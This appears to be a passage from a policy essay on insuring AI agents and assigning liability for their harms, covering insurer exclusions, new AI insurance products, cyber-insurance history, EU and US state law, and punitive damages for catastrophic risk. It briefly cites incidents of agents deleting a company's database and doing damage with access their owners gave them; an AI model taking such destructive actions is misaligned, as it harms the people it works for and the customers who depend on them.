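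A co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. But according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a Verisk executive who had helped write them did not know in July 2026 how many insurers were using them. Some insurers have written their own exclusions. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes, applies to any use of AI and even to a policyholder's failure to spot AI-generated content from someone else.

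Verisk's exclusions make little difference to a firm whose agent deletes a database, because standard general liability policies already exclude most losses of electronic data. That firm would rely more on its cyber policy. Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But many cyber policies require a security event, such as a break-in, and most of the harmful incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* involved no attacker. If an agent does great damage with access its owner gave it, an insurer may say that this is not a cyber event.

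Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it. An exclusion leaves a company to bear its own loss, which should make it more careful, but only if it notices the exclusion. Hinton (2026) says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that many companies have lost cover without realising it. An exclusion also gives a company no discount for using a sandbox.

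### New cover for agents

Several companies now sell insurance specifically for AI, or plan to. Their terms differ most in how closely they check the customer.

| Company | What it covers | How it checks the customer |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Losses from an agent's false answers and data leaks | Tests the agent against a standard, AIUC-1 |
| Testudo | Claims by others over AI errors, copyright, defamation, injury, property damage and leaked data | Promises no invasive audits |
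| Harbor (planned) | Risk that remains after its own controls | Monitors every agent and blocks bad actions |

AIUC combines the standard, the audit and the insurance, and bases its prices on how safe the agent is, according to Fortune (2025). AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check whether an agent's answers are supported by its sources. An agent also has to reach set scores in quarterly tests. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) names one buyer, ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents.

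*AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) describes Harbor's plan to have the insurer run the safeguard, which would solve the problem of checking whether customers use it. Testudo's approach is easier for customers, but without an audit Testudo has less basis for rewarding those who use a sandbox. Testudo's policy would not have paid to rebuild PocketOS's own records, though it might have covered claims from the rental companies.

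Standalone AI insurance policies pay at most $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues. That would be more than enough for PocketOS, but the Change Healthcare breach cost UnitedHealth more than 60 times that amount in a single year.

There seems to be no public evidence that insurance for AI agents has led any buyer to add a safeguard. An insurer could test this by offering a random half of its customers a discount for running their agents in a sandbox, then comparing how many customers in each half do so.

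Demand is also uncertain. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance for generative AI and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But most owners of high-risk homes go without subsidised flood insurance, so stated interest in disaster cover is weak evidence that people will buy it.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurers have sold policies for more than two decades, and researchers disagree about whether these policies made customers safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that they mostly didn't. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed how customers had set up their safeguards. Brokers and customers resisted closer checks, and an insurer that insisted on them risked losing business. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's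 revenue and industry, so better security often earned no discount.

A questionnaire about company policy would not have revealed the unprotected server at Change Healthcare.

Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers often didn't know which safeguards worked. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept details of the customer's security out of the record, in case a court used them as evidence of carelessness. This reduced what the customer might have to pay but made it harder to prevent the next attack.

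Multi-factor authentication is the best example of insurers getting customers to adopt a safeguard. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard. Trout says that insurers now generally require it, and that many also scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form. But Trout and colleagues acknowledge that competition had kept insurers from insisting on it earlier. Insurers became stricter only after heavy losses. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how insurers doubled or tripled many premiums after an unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020.

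Trout and colleagues also offer two statistical arguments that insurers reduce losses. Among large cyber insurers, the quarter with the lowest claims relative to premiums did far better than average, and the gap between the best and worst insurers widened during the ransomware surge. This is weak evidence, because ranking insurers by their claims would produce a gap even if they differed only by luck. Careful insurers may also have attracted safer customers.

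The other argument comes from a survey of German businesses. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured firms and by 250% in the economy as a whole. But firms that buy insurance may already take security more seriously.

The evidence suggests that insurers can get more companies to adopt a safeguard if it is cheap, widely understood and easy to check. A company-wide sandbox setting could qualify, but careful reading of permission prompts couldn't because insurers have no practical way to check it.

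### Fault and strict liability

Liability insurance is worth buying only if the people harmed can make the company pay. Under fault-based liability, a company pays for harm it caused by being careless. American courts often judge carelessness by the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, as the opening example did. A firm that skipped a $3.33 sandbox would be at fault if the sandbox would have prevented $20 a day in expected harm to customers.

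Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm even if it was careful. In the example, a company with a sandbox still causes an expected loss of $5 a day. It would owe nothing under a fault rule if the court considered the sandbox sufficient, but strict liability would make it pay the full $5. That would give it a reason to look for further safeguards and to ask whether the agent's work was worth the remaining risk.

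Contracts often keep either rule from applying to the company that made the tool. Software makers usually disclaim liability in their terms of service, and American courts still generally allow this, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains. A small customer can rarely negotiate different terms.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive limits such disclaimers. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker is liable for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless, and a contract can't remove that liability. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

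But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for work. Someone whose agent deleted their family photos might be able to claim, but PocketOS could not have used the directive to recover the cost of its lost bookings. Liability under the directive also falls on those who make or supply a product, not on a firm that only uses an agent.

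The EU had also considered a separate directive to help people harmed by AI systems. The European Commission withdrew it, according to Tech Policy Press.

### State laws for large AI developers

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The dates and duties in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

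| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These duties apply only to large developers of frontier models. They would cover a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but not PocketOS or any other firm that only uses an agent. So none of the three laws requires such a firm to put its coding agent in a sandbox.

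The penalties are also small compared with the harm the laws are meant to prevent. SB 53 caps them at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. They still support the law because it is meant to make companies disclose risks and incidents, which could eventually give insurers and governments better data. But insurers would still learn little from reports of frontier-model catastrophes about how often agents delete databases.

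### Liability with compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance could give even a firm with few assets a reason to be careful. The firm with $50,000 in the earlier example skipped the sandbox because it had so little to lose. If the law made it carry $500,000 of cover, using a sandbox would cut its premium from $8,000 to $1,600 a year per developer. This works only if the insurer can check the sandbox and someone can hold the firm liable. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that without liability, insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of harm.

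Workers' compensation is an encouraging precedent. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for injuries at work, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved in those years, so it is hard to say how much insurance contributed.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) nevertheless argues against a broad insurance mandate. Insurers add less for small risks and for products that harm their own buyers, because customers already punish a careless supplier. Trout would require insurance only from a few large AI developers and only for catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together. Each developer would then have a financial interest in checking the others. This could help with catastrophic risks, but it would change nothing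 for the small firm in the example.

Some possible catastrophes are too large for any insurer. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that ordinary damages can't deter a developer from causing them. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company and use up its insurance, one ten times worse would cost the company no more. Weil proposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI development. He also proposes that courts award punitive damages, beyond what compensates the victim, after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, so that a developer pays for the larger risk while it still can.

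Suppose a developer worth $10 billion takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 million, because it can't lose more than $10 billion. Suppose the same recklessness also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident, for which a court would add $990 million in punitive damages. That raises the developer's expected loss by $99 million, which makes up the difference, and the developer can afford to pay the award.

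The court would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 risk, though, with even less evidence than an insurer has for ordinary accidents. If the true risk were 1 in 100,000, the award would be about ten times too high. Insurance might not spread the cost into regular premiums either, because Verisk has written a new exclusion for punitive damages, according to PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025). The developer would still have to pay, so the deterrent would remain, but the award would be another large bill that the developer might never expect to receive.

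In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also acknowledges that liability alone can't get companies to fund enough safety research, because much of the benefit goes to others.

### Proof, cost and slower adoption

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim still has to show what caused the harm. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes how a business may blame an agent's developer, who may reply that the business set the agent up badly. Requiring companies to keep logs of what their agents do would help victims and insurers, but not much when the harm is hard to trace, as with identity fraud years after a data leak.

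In an abstract on LexBlog, the law professor Mark Geistfeld objects that strict liability can make people pay twice for insurance. Many injured people already have coverage such as health insurance, yet they would also pay for the company's liability insurance through higher prices. The extra safety might not be worth that cost. The objection is stronger for injuries than for destroyed business data, which fewer victims are likely to have insured.

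Higher costs could also discourage firms from using helpful agents. In the example, the premium and the sandbox together cost $2,400 a year per developer. If a developer's time is worth $100 an hour, an agent that saves more than 24 hours a year would still be worth using. Insurance might even speed adoption. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors.

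A badly designed requirement could do more harm. The throwaway prototype in the opening section has an expected loss of only $60 a year, so a fair premium would be about $80, probably less than it costs to write and check a policy. If the law made every user of an agent buy the same $8,000 cover, people would abandon many harmless projects. A requirement limited to agents that can reach other people's money or data would avoid most of that harm.
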